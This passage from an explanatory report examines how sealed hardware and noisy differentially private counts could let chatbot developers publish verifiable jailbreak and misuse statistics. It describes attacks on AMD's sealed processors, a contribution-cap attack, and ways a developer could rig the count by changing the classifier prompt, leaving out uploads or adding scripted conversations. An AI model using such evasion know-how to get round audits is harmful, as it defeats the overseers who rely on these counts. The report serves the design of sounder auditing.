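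A more direct attack on AMD's hardware, called Mior, became public in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), a team at ETH Zurich interfered with the processor's start-up, which let them read and change a sealed machine's memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team also made a malicious machine produce an attestation report that described a harmless one. In Google's system, such a forged report could cause phones to encrypt their data for a program that spies on users.

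The attacker needs control of the server's basic software, which an operator has. The researchers tested one recent AMD processor, not Google's system. AMD listed new security firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers a further update in December. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, says they had corrupted the same part of the processor "yet again", so more attacks of this kind seem likely.

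Firmware can't fix every vulnerability. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to an attack that reads signals between the processor and its memory. It states that SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks and that the company plans no fix. A developer under audit should therefore not keep the sealed machines in its own building.

Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker is independent of the operator and doesn't collude with it. AMD is a separate company from Google, but Tandon lists Google's own AI chips (TPUs) as one way to run larger models. If Google used them, it would be vouching for part of the hardware meant to keep Google out. Nvidia's chips, which Google is also considering, would avoid this conflict.

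### Fake uploads

An operator could surround Maria's upload with fake ones, much like the planted conversations in the attack on the copy of Anthropic's system. The noise in the total would still protect her.

The contribution caps need the same protection. If analysts don't choose a cap, Google's system sets it near the 83rd percentile of uploads. Cheu and colleagues describe an attack on an exact version of this rule. The attacker adds 82 uploads that each touch one category and 17 that each touch two. The target's upload is then the 83rd of 100, so the cap reveals whether it touches one category or two. To prevent this, the system adds noise when it estimates the percentile, using a random subset of uploads that it excludes from the main count. By their formula, choosing one cap at ε = 1 takes about 5,000 uploads.

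### Adding cryptography

Sealed hardware has to decrypt each record to process it, so a leak can expose individual users. In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova announced a second layer of protection in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*. Each phone encrypts a number so that the server can add up the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Small groups of phones then help decrypt only the total, with noise added. The server never holds a single phone's number in readable form, even if the sealed hardware fails.

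Earlier versions required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages. With the new method, a phone sends its data in a single message. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Willow*. Google plans to use the system to measure how well SafetyCore, which supports safety features on Android phones, detects unwanted content.

This is close to a safety statistic, but the method only adds up numbers and can't run a language model on encrypted text, so each phone has to label its own content first. The cryptography also doesn't necessarily stop a server from tampering with the inputs. The abstract of a competing protocol, published by the cryptographers' association IACR (2025), notes that Willow lacks this protection. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that Willow instead relies on a separate committee to verify the sum.

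### Verified privacy and verified accuracy

Lagzdin and Ramage's statement that outsiders can link every part of the processing to published code is true of the programs. But the access policy doesn't fix the model's weights or prompt, which Google loads while the program is running. Cheu and colleagues explain that they also left the contribution caps out of the policy, because the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on their exact values.

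| Part of the calculation | Fixed by the policy? | Consequence for a jailbreak count |
|---|---|---|
| ε, δ and the noise algorithm | Yes | The developer can't rig the noise |
| How often an upload can count | Yes | The developer can't redraw the noise |
| The program that runs the model | Yes | Each upload gets its label separately |
| The model's weights and prompt | No | The developer decides what counts as a jailbreak |
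| The contribution cap | No | A low cap can hide the heaviest abusers |
| Which uploads enter the count | No | The developer can leave out banned accounts |

Google's freedom to change the prompt doesn't harm privacy. Suppose Google changed it to "answer 'reminder' if the speaker is Maria, and 'meeting' otherwise". Maria's upload would still change the counts by no more than the cap allows, and the noise would hide that change. This holds because the program resets the model after every upload, so hers can't affect anyone else's label.

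Tandon sums up the design as "Any prompt in", with a differentially private table out. This helps product research, because developers can ask new questions without a new privacy review. But it leaves a serious gap when a company reports on its own safety. The developer of the invented service could change the prompt to count only successful jailbreaks, which would cut the count for the common type from 20,000 to 2,000, and every check by a phone or an outside researcher would still pass.

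### What a misuse count would need

The developer would first have to commit to a specific classifier. Access policies already contain required settings, so a policy could also include the hashes of the model's weights and prompt, the list of categories and the cap. Any change would then create a new entry in the public log, so readers could see whether a fall in jailbreaks coincided with a new classifier. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) proposes a related design that runs generative models in sealed hardware and produces tamper-resistant evidence of what they computed.

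Publishing the classifier itself would let abusers test jailbreaks against it at home until one got through. The developer could instead publish only the hashes and let an auditor inspect the model and prompt in confidence. If the policy also needed the auditor's signature, as Eichner and colleagues suggest, the developer couldn't switch to another classifier on its own.

The hash shows that the same model labelled every conversation, but that model could still miss many jailbreaks. An auditor would need to plant test conversations or relabel real ones to measure how many it finds. The developer could then put the result on record. According to the abstract of a Google talk at the Transparency.dev Summit, the signed statements that Google logs about its programs should contain claims that others can prove false. "Recall of at least 90% on the auditor's test set" would be such a claim.

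The developer would also have to show that all its traffic enters the count. Google's key service controls which programs can open an upload, but nothing forces the operator to submit every upload. The developer could run the chatbot itself in sealed hardware and have it number and sign each conversation. The counting program could then withhold the total if any conversation's number was missing. This would detect whether the developer had deleted logs or left out banned accounts, as long as it had no second, unsealed set of servers. Planted conversations could help reveal such servers.

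Signatures would also stop the developer from inserting invented records, but the developer could still use scripted accounts to hold millions of harmless conversations with the chatbot. That would lower the published jailbreak rate without reducing the number of jailbreaks, so an auditor should look at both.

### Chatbots that already keep readable logs

Recorder's transcripts start out on users' phones, so sealed hardware lets Google study them without collecting readable text. Chatbot developers generally have the text already, so sending a copy through sealed hardware would hide nothing from them. Sealed hardware would mainly help them show an auditor which classifier ran on which records, without giving another organisation a readable copy.

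Some companies are building AI services designed to keep the operator out. Google's Private AI Compute runs AI models on sealed servers that Google's administrators can't enter. Meta's Private Processing is a similar system for WhatsApp. But SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research showing that an attacker can redirect a connection from a genuine sealed server to a compromised machine without the user's knowledge. It lists Meta's system among those affected.

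If a developer kept no readable chatbot logs, noisy counts might be its only view of misuse. A sealed classifier could block requests or suspend accounts automatically, but nobody could read the conversation to decide whether a suspension was fair, or study a new jailbreak that the classifier had missed. The developer would also struggle to preserve the conversations about serious self-harm that California will require companies to keep in some cases.

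A compromise would be to keep conversations sealed unless the classifier flags them, and to state this exception in the public access policy. Reviewers could then investigate abuse and check the classifier for false positives. How much privacy this leaves depends heavily on the classifier. The invented service's classifier flags about 68,000 conversations a month for the common jailbreak, about 50,000 of them innocent.
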